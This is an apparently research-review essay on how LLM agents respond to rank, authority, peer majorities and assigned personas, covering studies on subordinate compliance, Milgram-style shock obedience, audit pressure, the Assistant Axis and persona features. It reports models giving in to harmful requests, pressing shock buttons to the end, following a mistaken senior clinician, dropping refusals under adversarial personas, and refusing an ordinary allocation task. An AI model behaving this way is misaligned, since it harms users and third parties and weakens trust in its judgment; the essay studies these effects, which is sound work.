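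An experimenter would have to vary the model's rank, the other speaker's rank and the other speaker's accuracy independently to separate their effects. No experiment so far has done this, and several have changed both ranks at once.

### Conversations between bosses and subordinates

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had agents talk to each other in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, or head chef and sous chef. Each role came with a short description of a person, such as a middle school teacher who likes teaching math creatively. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5 percent of the pairs they checked. The researchers ran the conversations on six models and looked for four effects that psychologists have found in people.

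People of higher status tend to say "we" more and "I" less. Among the models, GPT-4.1 showed this pattern most clearly. "I", "me" and "my" fell from 2.3 percent of words for its low-status speakers to 1.7 percent for its high-status speakers, while "we", "us" and "our" rose from 2.9 to 3.7 percent. GPT-5 showed a similar difference, and two Llama models showed a much smaller one. Qwen 2.5 7B and a Phi model showed no difference.

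People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to the person they are talking to, which linguists call coordination. Vijjini and colleagues tracked eight kinds of common words, such as articles and prepositions. For example, a principal talking to a teacher coordinated on articles if the principal used them at a rate closer to the usual rate for teachers than for principals. Speakers played by the open-weight models coordinated on six or seven of the eight. Those played by the GPT models coordinated on about four, roughly what would be expected by chance.

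Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes the lower-ranking agents as more likely to coordinate, but the difference between ranks was not statistically significant. The open-weight models mostly adapted in both directions.

The other two effects are closer to conformity and obedience. In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind on everyday subjects such as health or finance. In the compliance test, one agent made a request that a model should refuse, such as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with it about four times in five. The table shows how often the other agent gave in:

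| Model | Persuader ranks lower | Persuader ranks higher | Requester ranks lower | Requester ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every difference fits the stereotype of the obedient subordinate, but none is large. Higher rank added 2 to 6 points to persuasion, and subordinates complied 2 to 4 points more often than superiors. The compliance effect is bigger in relative terms, at 30 to 60 percent. Vijjini and colleagues report the compliance gap for Llama 3.1 70B inconsistently, as 2.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another.

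Within the same family, larger models were less sensitive to rank. The persuasion gap fell from 6.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 1.6 in the 70-billion one, and from 4.7 in a small Qwen model to 1.8 in a large one. The rank effects also shrank slightly as conversations went on.

Vijjini and colleagues then defined each effect for the models and asked for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. When asked for none, GPT-5 gave in to persuasion less than 2 percent of the time and to harmful requests at most 0.3 percent of the time, whatever the other agent's rank. The gap between ranks disappeared mainly because the model resisted everybody. Llama 3.1 8B still had a persuasion gap of 4.9 points.

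We can't tell from these conversations whose rank mattered. When a principal persuades a teacher, the persuader has the higher rank and the listener the lower, and swapping the roles changes both ranks at once. No version of the persuasion or compliance test paired equals, so the results could come from subordinates who yield more, superiors who yield less, or both. The persuaders also wrote most of their own arguments, and a model playing a justice may argue more confidently than the same model playing a lawyer. The listener might then be responding to the argument instead of the rank. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their gender and race experiments by giving every persona the same opening argument.

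### Senior and junior copies of one model

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, included the comparison between equals. Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment in which people judged shapes after learning a partner's military rank, which was irrelevant to the task. In Barkett's version, two agents separately rated how positive a movie review was, from 0 to 1. Each then learned about its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted any move of more than 0.01 toward the partner's rating as deference.

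In some pairs, both agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. In others, one ran on GPT-4.1-nano and the other on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. Each row covers about 500 reviews:

| Pair | Ranks | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Nano and nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | None stated | 75.8% | 75.4% |
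| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When two copies of the same model were paired, the junior deferred 15 percentage points more than copies of equal rank did, and the senior deferred 18 points less. In pairs of different models, GPT-4.1-nano's deference fell from 76 to 37 percent when Barkett made it the senior. The senior label had almost no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the junior label had little effect on either model.

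Barkett concludes that real ability overrides rank, and suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable. The figures don't fit that explanation well. If GPT-4.1-nano had sensed that GPT-3.5-turbo was weaker, it should have deferred to it less than to a copy of itself. Instead, its rate of deference was 76 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo and 43 percent with the copy.

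A simpler explanation is that the agents' first ratings differed more often in mixed pairs. An agent can't move toward a rating it already shares, and two copies of one model are likely to start with the same rating more often than two different models are. This would also explain why the junior label had no effect in mixed pairs. If the agents started with equal ratings in, say, a fifth of trials, deference could not have risen much above 77 percent. Publishing the deference rates for only the trials where the first ratings differed would settle this.

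GPT-3.5-turbo may also just be insensitive to rank. Its deference stayed between 74 and 78 percent whether Barkett called it senior, junior or equal, or gave it no rank. Barkett didn't pair two copies of it, so we don't know whether rank would affect it when its partner is equally able.

The wording of the rank mattered a great deal. In a pilot, Barkett gave the agents only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience, and the gap between senior and junior was 6 points and not significant. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett named one agent the "senior expert and team leader" and stated whose judgment took precedence. Barkett notes that this is close to an instruction about how to weigh the two ratings. Bose's sentence about group harmony was also close to an instruction.

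### Kinds of power

In the 1950s, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven distinguished several sources of power over other people. A person with legitimate power holds a formal position, one with referent power has other people's respect or affection, and one with expert power has knowledge or skill. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested three titles of each kind:

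- **Legitimate:** Judge, Foreman, Management
- **Referent:** Supervisor, Leader, Mentor
- **Expert:** Specialist, Expert, Attorney

The grouping is debatable, since a supervisor also holds a formal position and a judge is also an expert in law.

Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, a question that rarely has a definite answer. One agent, called General Public, spoke first. The other had one of the nine titles but otherwise the same prompt. They alternated for 12 turns. Choi and colleagues recorded the titled agent's choice after its first turn, then measured how often the General Public agent's choice matched it at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12.

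Agreement usually rose by turn 4 and then stayed about level. These are the average rises between turns 1 and 4, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates for 80 examples in the first set and 60 in the second:

| Kind of power | GPT-4o, first set | GPT-4o, second set | DeepSeek R1, first set | DeepSeek R1, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
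| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Legitimate power was the weakest in GPT-4o but not in DeepSeek R1, although Choi and colleagues conclude that it is the weakest in both. In DeepSeek R1, legitimate titles did as well as expert ones on the first set and best of all on the second. DeepSeek's agents already agreed about 80 to 90 percent of the time at turn 1, so there was little room for any title to stand out.

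Part of the rises in agreement above may have nothing to do with power. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two agents both called General Public and changed only the second agent's label. Agreement still rose by 3 to 8 points between turns 1 and 4 when there was no title.

The relabeled conversations suggest that a title also changes how the agent that has it responds. On the first set, two GPT-4o agents called General Public initially agreed on 91 percent of examples. They agreed on 74 percent when the second agent was called Mentor and 54 percent when it was called Judge, although the conversation was the same. Choi and colleagues infer that authority works mainly because titled agents keep to their own view while the General Public agent is flexible. This is consistent with Barkett's finding that senior agents deferred much less than equals did.

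Some of that apparent firmness may be reluctance to choose. In the first experiment, titled GPT-4o agents scored the two pieces of writing equally in 12 to 45 percent of cases, and the General Public agent did not switch to a tie to match them. Choi and colleagues excluded those cases and found that in those that remained, the General Public agent's agreement with the titled agent rose by 29 to 36 points between turns 1 and 4, so it evidently yielded a good deal too. In DeepSeek R1, which rarely chose a tie, a title lowered the initial agreement by 6 to 14 points on the first set but did not consistently lower it on the second.

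### A mistaken senior doctor

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), only the rank shown on another speaker changed. Five agents handled a patient's case one after another:

1. The first added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second applied the clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, Plan A.
3. The third, a senior clinician whose prompt made it distrust "paper data", recommended the wrong treatment, Plan B.
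4. The fourth checked for allergies, dangerous drug combinations and dosing errors.
5. The fifth wrote the final plan.

The final plan was correct in all 10 runs when nothing in the last two agents' prompts presented the clinician as an authority. It was wrong in all 10 runs when their prompts stressed that the clinician was highly experienced, even though they also warned that authorities can be wrong. In that condition, the agent that checked for errors also switched to Plan B.

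This is the largest effect of rank in any of these experiments, and the comparison is well controlled, because the clinician gave the same bad advice and the other agents kept their roles. But ten runs of the same pipeline mainly show that the model responds consistently to this prompt, not how often a senior doctor's mistake would get through in other cases or with a less emphatic description. The checking agent was also told not to add its own clinical reasoning, which made it a poor safeguard against a plan that was wrong but not dangerous.

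In other experiments, the source's rank made little difference. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested eight models with norms backed by different levels of authority, from "a few people mentioned it casually" to an order from executives. Average conformity stayed between 80 and 88 percent and did not rise with authority. Conformity was already so high after a casual remark that an order from executives could not have raised it much.

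*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) found the opposite in older models. Most of its agents followed an authority more than a crowd, whereas people typically respond to both about equally.

### Partner, peer, outsider, client

The most informative comparison of sources comes from accounting. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), the model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a fictional manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2 million. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. The model's rank stayed the same throughout, but the person challenging it was either the partner in charge, another senior associate, a reviewer from a different firm, or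 the client's chief financial officer.

Across 12 model settings from four families, the agents revised their estimates when the partner, the peer or the outside reviewer challenged them, but in most settings not when the client did. Some agents moved in whichever direction the challenger wanted, while others moved only toward the more cautious estimate. When the partner or the client hinted at a benefit to the agent's career, the agent revised less and called the offer a threat to its independence.

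Rank doesn't explain this pattern. The outside reviewer had no authority over the associate and the peer had no higher rank, yet both influenced it. The client, unlike the other two, had a stake in the answer. Wang cites a classic experiment in which human auditors became more willing to approve a misstated balance when a superior told them to, but not significantly more willing when peers pressured them. Clients also sway human auditors, at least up to a point. So the models responded more to peers and less to clients than human auditors do.

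### When the real authority is the system prompt

In chat models, the system prompt is also supposed to outrank the user's messages. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In one version, the first instruction was in the system prompt and the second in the user's message. In the others, both were in the user's message but were attributed to different sources, either a chief executive and an intern, a scientific journal and a blog, or a majority and a minority.

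Earlier work had found that models often ignore the system prompt in such conflicts but reliably follow the socially superior source. To find out why, Zeng examined the model's internal signals. Those that predicted which instruction the model would follow were similar for the executive, the journal and the majority, but different for the system prompt. Zeng also estimated how much each instruction influenced the first word of the model's reply. The majority's instruction had at least as much influence as the minority's in 71 percent of prompts, while the system prompt had at least as much as the user's instruction in only 7 percent.

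This model seems to have treated a job title as a sign of credibility, like expertise or popularity, rather than as a right to give orders. The finding comes from one small, old model, and developers have since trained models specifically to prioritize the system prompt.

### Do senior agents use their position?

If a title makes an agent firmer, putting a model in charge of a group should protect it from its weaker members' mistakes. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played the senior role in a scientific conference, the US Supreme Court and a committee of the British Parliament. The researchers wrote the subordinates' material in advance, as Asch scripted his confederates, and changed one feature of it at a time.

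At the conference, one agent read a real paper and its reviews and recommended whether to accept it, and a more senior agent made the final decision. Three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The senior agent sided with the three vague reviews in 20 percent of cases when it ran on Claude Opus 5 and in 71 percent when it ran on GLM-5.3. The average across the eight models was 48 percent.

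A model that sides with the majority is not always yielding, because the real decision may have been wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore had the models judge the papers without reviews, and the models disagreed with the real decision 31 percent of the time. Reading the reviews raised that rate by 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing all numerical scores barely changed the result, so the models were not simply averaging numbers. In a smaller test, four models followed larger majorities more often: 28 percent of the time for two-to-one, 53 percent for three-to-one and 62 percent for four-to-one.

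The second tier of authority added almost nothing. The final decision matched the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.

The agents were much better at keeping factual errors out of their rulings. In the court cases, one side's lawyers misstated a fact about the case's history, such as what the lower court had decided, but the record stated it correctly. Only 2.9 percent of rulings repeated the mistake. Xie and colleagues point out that the models may have remembered these real cases instead of checking the record. In the parliamentary inquiries, each witness's claim came with two stated limitations, such as a small sample. The agents left out both limitations for 47 percent of the claims they cited. That figure depends on the reader, since the three human annotators' estimates ranged from 14 to 85 percent.

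Spelling out the duties of the role reduced deference. When the prompt told the conference agent to decide independently and override recommendations that merely counted votes, it followed the vague majority in 28 percent of cases, slightly less often than the models' own readings of the papers would predict. The prompt also lowered agreement from 99 to 91 percent when the majority's reviews were detailed and supported the real decision, so it made the agents somewhat more likely to disagree with majorities in general.

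These results show that a senior title alone was not enough to make most models weigh arguments over votes. They don't show that seniority made the agents worse, because Xie and colleagues did not give the same material to an agent without a senior title. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) suggests that giving a manager authority over the other agents' work might make the output worse. It compared two teams with the same five roles that differed in a single link of that authority.

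### Why the results conflict

Barkett's senior agents mostly ignored their junior partner, while the senior agents at the conference often followed their reviewers. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. Barkett's agent had already given its own rating and then read that its judgment took precedence. The conference agent had no earlier answer to defend, and its job was to turn other people's opinions into a decision. It also faced three reviewers who agreed with one another, rather than a single partner.

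Rank may also have less effect when a model already has a position. The doctor's rank reversed every decision in a pipeline whose last agents had to choose between two plans proposed by others. Rank made a moderate difference to Barkett's agents, which had rated the review themselves. It made a small difference in Vijjini and colleagues' conversations, and the difference was especially small for harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse regardless of who asks. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also used different models and very different descriptions of rank.

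Barkett's pilot shows that wording explains some of the conflict, but the effect of wording varies. A doctorate and long experience hardly affected the movie ratings, yet a reminder of the doctor's experience was enough to determine the treatment. Credentials may count for more in medicine, where experience is a good reason to trust someone, than in judging whether a movie review is positive.

The model also matters. GLM-5.3 followed the vague reviews three and a half times as often as Claude Opus 5 when given identical prompts. General ability doesn't reliably predict these differences. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index but last when Xie and colleagues averaged the three tests. In the conversations between bosses and subordinates, however, larger models were less sensitive to rank.

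The audit results suggest that what a model has read about a role also affects when it defers. Professional codes tell auditors to guard against pressure from clients and offers that threaten their independence, but say much less about resisting a colleague. The agents resisted clients and such offers but gave way to colleagues, even though real auditors have resisted that pressure. They may have been imitating the auditor described in the codes, much as the agreeable Teachers in the shock story behaved as people expect kind characters to.

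## Does the model with no assigned persona behave like one more character?

Many persona experiments use the same model without a persona as their baseline, and that baseline often behaves unlike any of the personas. Most of the models that Shah and colleagues tested agreed with users more often without a persona than as either agreeable or disagreeable characters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Gemini kept its answers to science questions more often without a persona than as a man, a woman or a member of any of four races. To interpret these gaps, we need to know what the default persona is. It may be one more character, chosen by the developer, or a set of habits that persist whichever character the model plays.

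### Two views of the assistant

A base model learns to continue any text it receives, so it has to predict what very different people would say next. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that we should distinguish the model from the characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly described a chatbot's side of a conversation as role-play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) start from the same idea in *The Assistant Axis*: developers train a model that can play many characters to play a particular one, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. On this "character view", a persona prompt replaces one character with another.

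According to the "overlay view", training gives the assistant lasting dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests and reassuring upset users, and a persona prompt only adds a role on top of them. On this view, a model playing a bus driver from Porto is still an assistant, pretending to be a bus driver because a user asked it to.

On the character view, the assistant is one character among many, so its yielding rate should depend on its traits and be close to the rates of similar characters, such as a consultant or a tutor. A persona could raise or lower that rate. On the overlay view, the assistant's dispositions persist under every role, so personas should share part of its behavior. Suppose new training made the assistant yield to wrong majorities 20 percentage points less often. The overlay view predicts that the model would also yield less when playing a bus driver or a pirate, while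 the character view predicts that the change would mostly affect characters who resemble the assistant.

The overlay view predicts that a model trained to refuse harmful orders would still refuse many of them when playing a cruel character. The character view predicts that the refusals would largely disappear once another character replaced the assistant, and that whether the model obeyed would then depend on that character.

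Another possibility, which neither view captures well, is that having any persona at all puts the model into a different mode. Kind, cruel and neutral characters would then all differ from the default in the same direction, and the default would not be just another character.

### How to compute the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the activations of the default assistant with those of many assigned roles:

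1. They listed 275 roles, from "consultant" and "teenager" to "ghost" and "hive", with five system prompts for each.
2. Each role answered 240 questions under each of its prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the role views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model judged whether each answer fully played the role, partly played it or didn't play it. The researchers discarded answers that didn't.
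4. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
5. They did the same for the default assistant, using no system prompt or a prompt such as "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's vector and the average of the fully played roles:

a = d − r̄

Here d is the assistant's vector and r̄ is the average role vector. The researchers measure how assistant-like an answer is by how far its activations lie along the direction of a.

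Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (7, 3) for a tutor, (1, 5) for a pirate, (1, 1) for a ghost and (8, 3) for the assistant. The three roles average (3, 3), so the axis is (8, 3) − (3, 3) = (5, 0). Position along this axis depends only on the first number, so the tutor (7) is close to the assistant (8), and the pirate and ghost (both 1) are far away. The second number distinguishes the pirate from the ghost but doesn't affect how assistant-like either one is.

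### Where the assistant lies

The assistant falls near one end of this axis almost by construction, because the axis is calculated from the difference between the assistant and the other roles. Better evidence comes from a second analysis, in which Lu and colleagues searched for the directions along which the roles differed most. The most important direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It was similar in all three models and closely matched the Assistant Axis.

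On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this main direction and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The assistant is therefore an extreme character in one respect and an average one in the others. How extreme it looks depends partly on the list of roles, which contains many fantastical beings. A list of only office workers might have produced a different main direction.

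The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of two base models toward the assistant end while the models completed sentences. After "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. After "I would describe myself as", they more often chose "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". This supports the character view, since developers appear to have built the assistant largely from helpful people whom the model had already learned to imitate. A character with that origin might well agree with users often, which would fit the high sycophancy of models without personas, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

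Other results fit the overlay view better. When Lu and colleagues assigned roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, the models usually still identified themselves as AI. Qwen, assigned the role of debugger, gave its name as Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it gave its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Some of the models assigned to be senior reviewers or junior experts in experiments on rank may therefore have been responding as the default assistant, with only a job title added.

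### Do personas keep the assistant's refusals?

The change in refusals is harder to explain with the overlay view. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received only the question. If the assistant's refusals normally persisted under an assigned role, these personas should not have removed most of them.

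People wrote those personas to get harmful answers, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. In another test, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then asked it something harmful. Roles further from the assistant led to more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Roles close to the assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to harmful answers more often.

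These results suggest that refusing is a trait of the assistant and of characters who resemble it. A persona that differs enough from the assistant can remove that trait, but such a persona isn't necessarily harmful.

### Personas that keep part of the assistant

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the overlay view. It compares three situations in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model: the default assistant answering a user, the model answering as one of four personas (a janitor named Jamy, an English teacher named Jane, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), and the model writing a story about other characters.

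They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate signals called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. To learn what a feature did, they amplified or suppressed it and read what the model wrote. One feature made the model validate the user's emotions.

The comparison covered 495 features from three layers, after removing those that were rare, equally common everywhere or tied to the wording of the prompts. The assistant shared 98 of these features with the personas but only 12 with the story characters. The feature for validating emotions was active in at least 99.5 percent of answers by the assistant and by every persona, including the dog. A feature for being Gemma, Google's language model, was active in 11 to 68 percent of answers, depending on the persona. Nearly all the features for the assistant's traits and identity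 were active in stories in 2.2 percent of cases or fewer.

Danilov and colleagues also identified two features as part of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character. One of these features was active in over 90 percent of each persona's answers but only 8 percent of the default assistant's. Suppressing both features made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character. The researchers conclude that a persona consists of a core of assistant features, the immersive mode and some features of its own.

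A difference between the prompts weakens this conclusion. The assistant and the personas received nearly the same messages, most of them from a user expressing an emotion, while the story prompts asked for a story in which a character expressed one. A feature for comforting the user would be irrelevant in a story, whoever the characters were. Amplifying features gives somewhat better evidence, because most of the features for assistant traits changed how personas spoke without changing story characters. But that test has a similar problem, since a story character has no user to reassure. A fairer comparison would ask the model to write a story in which Jane replies to the same messages.

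Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. They didn't test whether any of these features affect conformity or obedience, but their results give a reason to separate two forms of the Milgram experiment. If a prompt tells the model it is the teacher, the resulting persona may keep some of the assistant's restraint, while a teacher who is a character in a story may have much less.

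### Obedience without a personality

Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran the first form on 11 open-weight models. The model played Alice, who had to press the next of 12 numbered buttons whenever a learner called Bob made a mistake. Bob said "ouch" at buttons 5 and 6, begged to stop at 9 and 10, and stopped responding after button 11. Each time Alice refused, the experimenter gave the next of five prods, and the run ended if Alice refused again after the last one. Alice had a name and a task but no personality, so this isn't quite a test of the default persona.

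Some versions of the experiment added a threat to shut the model down or inserted button presses that the model hadn't chosen. The table leaves these out. Each model had 30 runs in which it could see its earlier comments and 30 in which the program deleted them and kept only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE":

| Model | Reached the last button, comments kept | Reached the last button, comments deleted | Average highest button, comments kept |
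|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 28 | 29 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 7 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 1 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 7.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

In the version that kept comments, which is closest to Milgram's procedure, the models reached the last button in 65 of 330 runs (20 percent), while 65 percent of Milgram's subjects did. Three models accounted for 63 of those 65 runs. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's statement that most models reached or approached the final shock is true only if each model is judged by its most obedient run in any version.

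Deleting the comments raised the total to 105 runs. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0 to 18, although its name, role and orders stayed the same. One explanation is that a model's own earlier objections help it refuse later, and without them it sees only a list of button presses to continue. A persona could easily have a smaller effect than deleting the comments did.

The program also ignored any reply in the wrong format and asked again. The two gpt-oss models broke the format in more than a third of their replies when comments were kept. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that many of these replies were refusals, and that after some of them the model complied when asked again. These models may therefore be less obedient than the table suggests.

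In the third-person shock story by Zakazov and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's Teacher without a personality reached stage 33.4 of 36 on average. As Alice, with comments kept, DeepSeek-V3 stopped on average between buttons 7 and 8 of 12, about when Bob first called the shocks very painful. We would expect this difference if personas keep some of the assistant's restraint and story characters don't. But the scripts differed in many other ways, and Zakazov and colleagues used a model to judge when the Teacher had stopped, so the comparison is only suggestive.

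CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, an interview with the neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion, reports higher obedience. Ben-Zion's team ran two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi through Milgram's scenario 80 times, and 79 percent of the agents went to 450 volts. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This human persona may therefore explain part of the high rate. Publishing how many runs needed the instruction, and how those runs ended, would show how much of the obedience depended on replacing the assistant with a human persona.

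Even without a persona prompt, a model may not remain its default self throughout such an experiment. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the assistant end of the axis in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the immersive features was active in 4 percent of the assistant's answers overall but in 23 percent when the user expressed stress. A learner who begs for the shocks to stop might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have measured this position during a Milgram experiment.

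### Conformity without a persona

The Asch-style test by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou comes closer to a pure test of the default persona, because each trial was a single message to one of six frontier models and described no character. When just one other participant chose a word that the model sometimes used itself, the model picked that word 22 percentage points more often. With five, the shift was close to its maximum. A single opponent had almost no effect on Asch's subjects, who could see the right answer for themselves, but the models were choosing between words that both fitted the sentence, so even one other opinion was useful evidence.

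The amount of conformity also depended on the model. With ten participants, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted toward such words by 33 points, the least of the six, and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73, the most. On the character view, the models differ because the companies trained different assistants. Lu and colleagues found differences of this sort in the older models they studied. Gemma's assistant was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, while Llama's was closer to diplomatic and supportive. The overlay view can explain the range equally well, as a difference in trained dispositions. To find out whether a model's default lies within the range of its personas, researchers would have to give the same sentences to many personas on that model.

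### Whom does the assistant count as its own group?

If the default persona is a character, part of that character is being an AI, so it might treat other AI systems as its own group. Soffer and colleagues tested this with 12 older open-weight models. The system prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant in a study and that some participants were "AI assistants like you" and others human. Seven peers then gave the same wrong answer:

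| Label on the seven peers | Model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistant | 17.4% |
| Human participant | 11.8% |
| Same model family | 16.4% |
| Different model family | 6.9% |

The models conformed significantly more to peers labeled as AI than to unlabeled peers, while labeling peers as human made no significant difference. The models also sided with a wrong AI majority more often when a single human gave the right answer than when nobody disagreed.

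This result is surprising for an assistant trained to serve people. Soffer and colleagues point out that if the model simply tended to please humans, it should have followed human majorities most. The assistant's sycophancy toward its user may therefore be separate from its tendency to conform to peers.

Models told that they belonged to Group Blue followed Blue peers 12 points more often than Green ones, while the gap between AI and human peers was less than 6 points. Since meaningless labels had the larger effect, the gap between AI and human peers doesn't show that the default persona has a sense of belonging with other AI systems. The models may have responded to the words "like you" in the prompt, as they would have for any group. A prompt can give an assigned persona a group in the same way, so in this respect the default persona behaves much like an assigned one.

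Models might also trust AI peers because they associate AI with ability. Eight of the nine tasks tested knowledge or reasoning, at which AI systems could be expected to do well. In another version, Soffer and colleagues didn't tell the model which group it belonged to and labeled the peers as either "safety-aligned" or not. The models followed aligned peers in 19.6 percent of trials and the others in 6.2 percent. Evidently, a label can make a peer more influential even when it doesn't describe a shared identity.

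The AI and human labels had no significant effect when the models reasoned step by step before answering. If identifying with AI systems is part of the assistant's character, it affects answers much more when the model doesn't reason first.

A more informative experiment would label the peers as human or AI without telling the model what it is. If the model still followed AI peers more, it would be identifying as an AI without being told to. Researchers could then give it a human persona. If it switched to following human peers more, the group it identifies with would depend on the persona. If it still followed AI peers more, part of its assistant identity would have persisted despite the persona.

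### Refusals that fall with either persona

Bose found the clearest sign that having a persona may matter more than which persona it is. One of the experiments in Bose's benchmark uses the minimal-group task, in which psychologists divide people into groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one of two painters, and ask them to share out points. People tend to favor their own group. Bose wanted to know whether gpt-oss-120B would do the same, but the model often refused to divide the points at all. These are its refusal rates, based on about 160 trials per figure:

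| Task | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Painters, not named | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Invented groups, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Invented groups, not named | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

The two personas have opposite traits, yet both made the model refuse much less often than it did by default in every version. If agreeableness explained the refusals, the default refusal rate should have fallen between the rates for the two personas.

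The Assistant Axis offers an explanation in which the default is still one character among others. Agreeable and disagreeable people may differ mostly along a direction where the assistant is near the middle. Any persona might also move the model some distance from the assistant end of the main axis, where refusals are most common. Both personas would then refuse less than the default, whatever their traits. But nobody has measured where Bose's two personas lie on such an axis, and Lu and colleagues didn't study gpt-oss-120B.

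Alternatively, receiving an identity may switch the model into something like the immersive mode. The task may then seem more like fiction, in which unequal treatment hurts nobody. Testing two personas can't show whether this is right, but the bare-name control that Bose suggests could. If "You are Ana" lowered refusals as much as the full descriptions did, identity alone would be enough to produce the effect. If it changed nothing, the descriptions would matter, even though they describe opposite people.

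These refusals also distort comparisons of how much each persona favors its own group. The default's score leaves out up to a quarter of its trials because it refused them, while the personas' scores leave out almost none. Milgram-type experiments have the same problem if researchers discard refusals as failed runs, because removing the most disobedient runs could make the default look about as obedient as a persona.

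### One end of a range, or something else?

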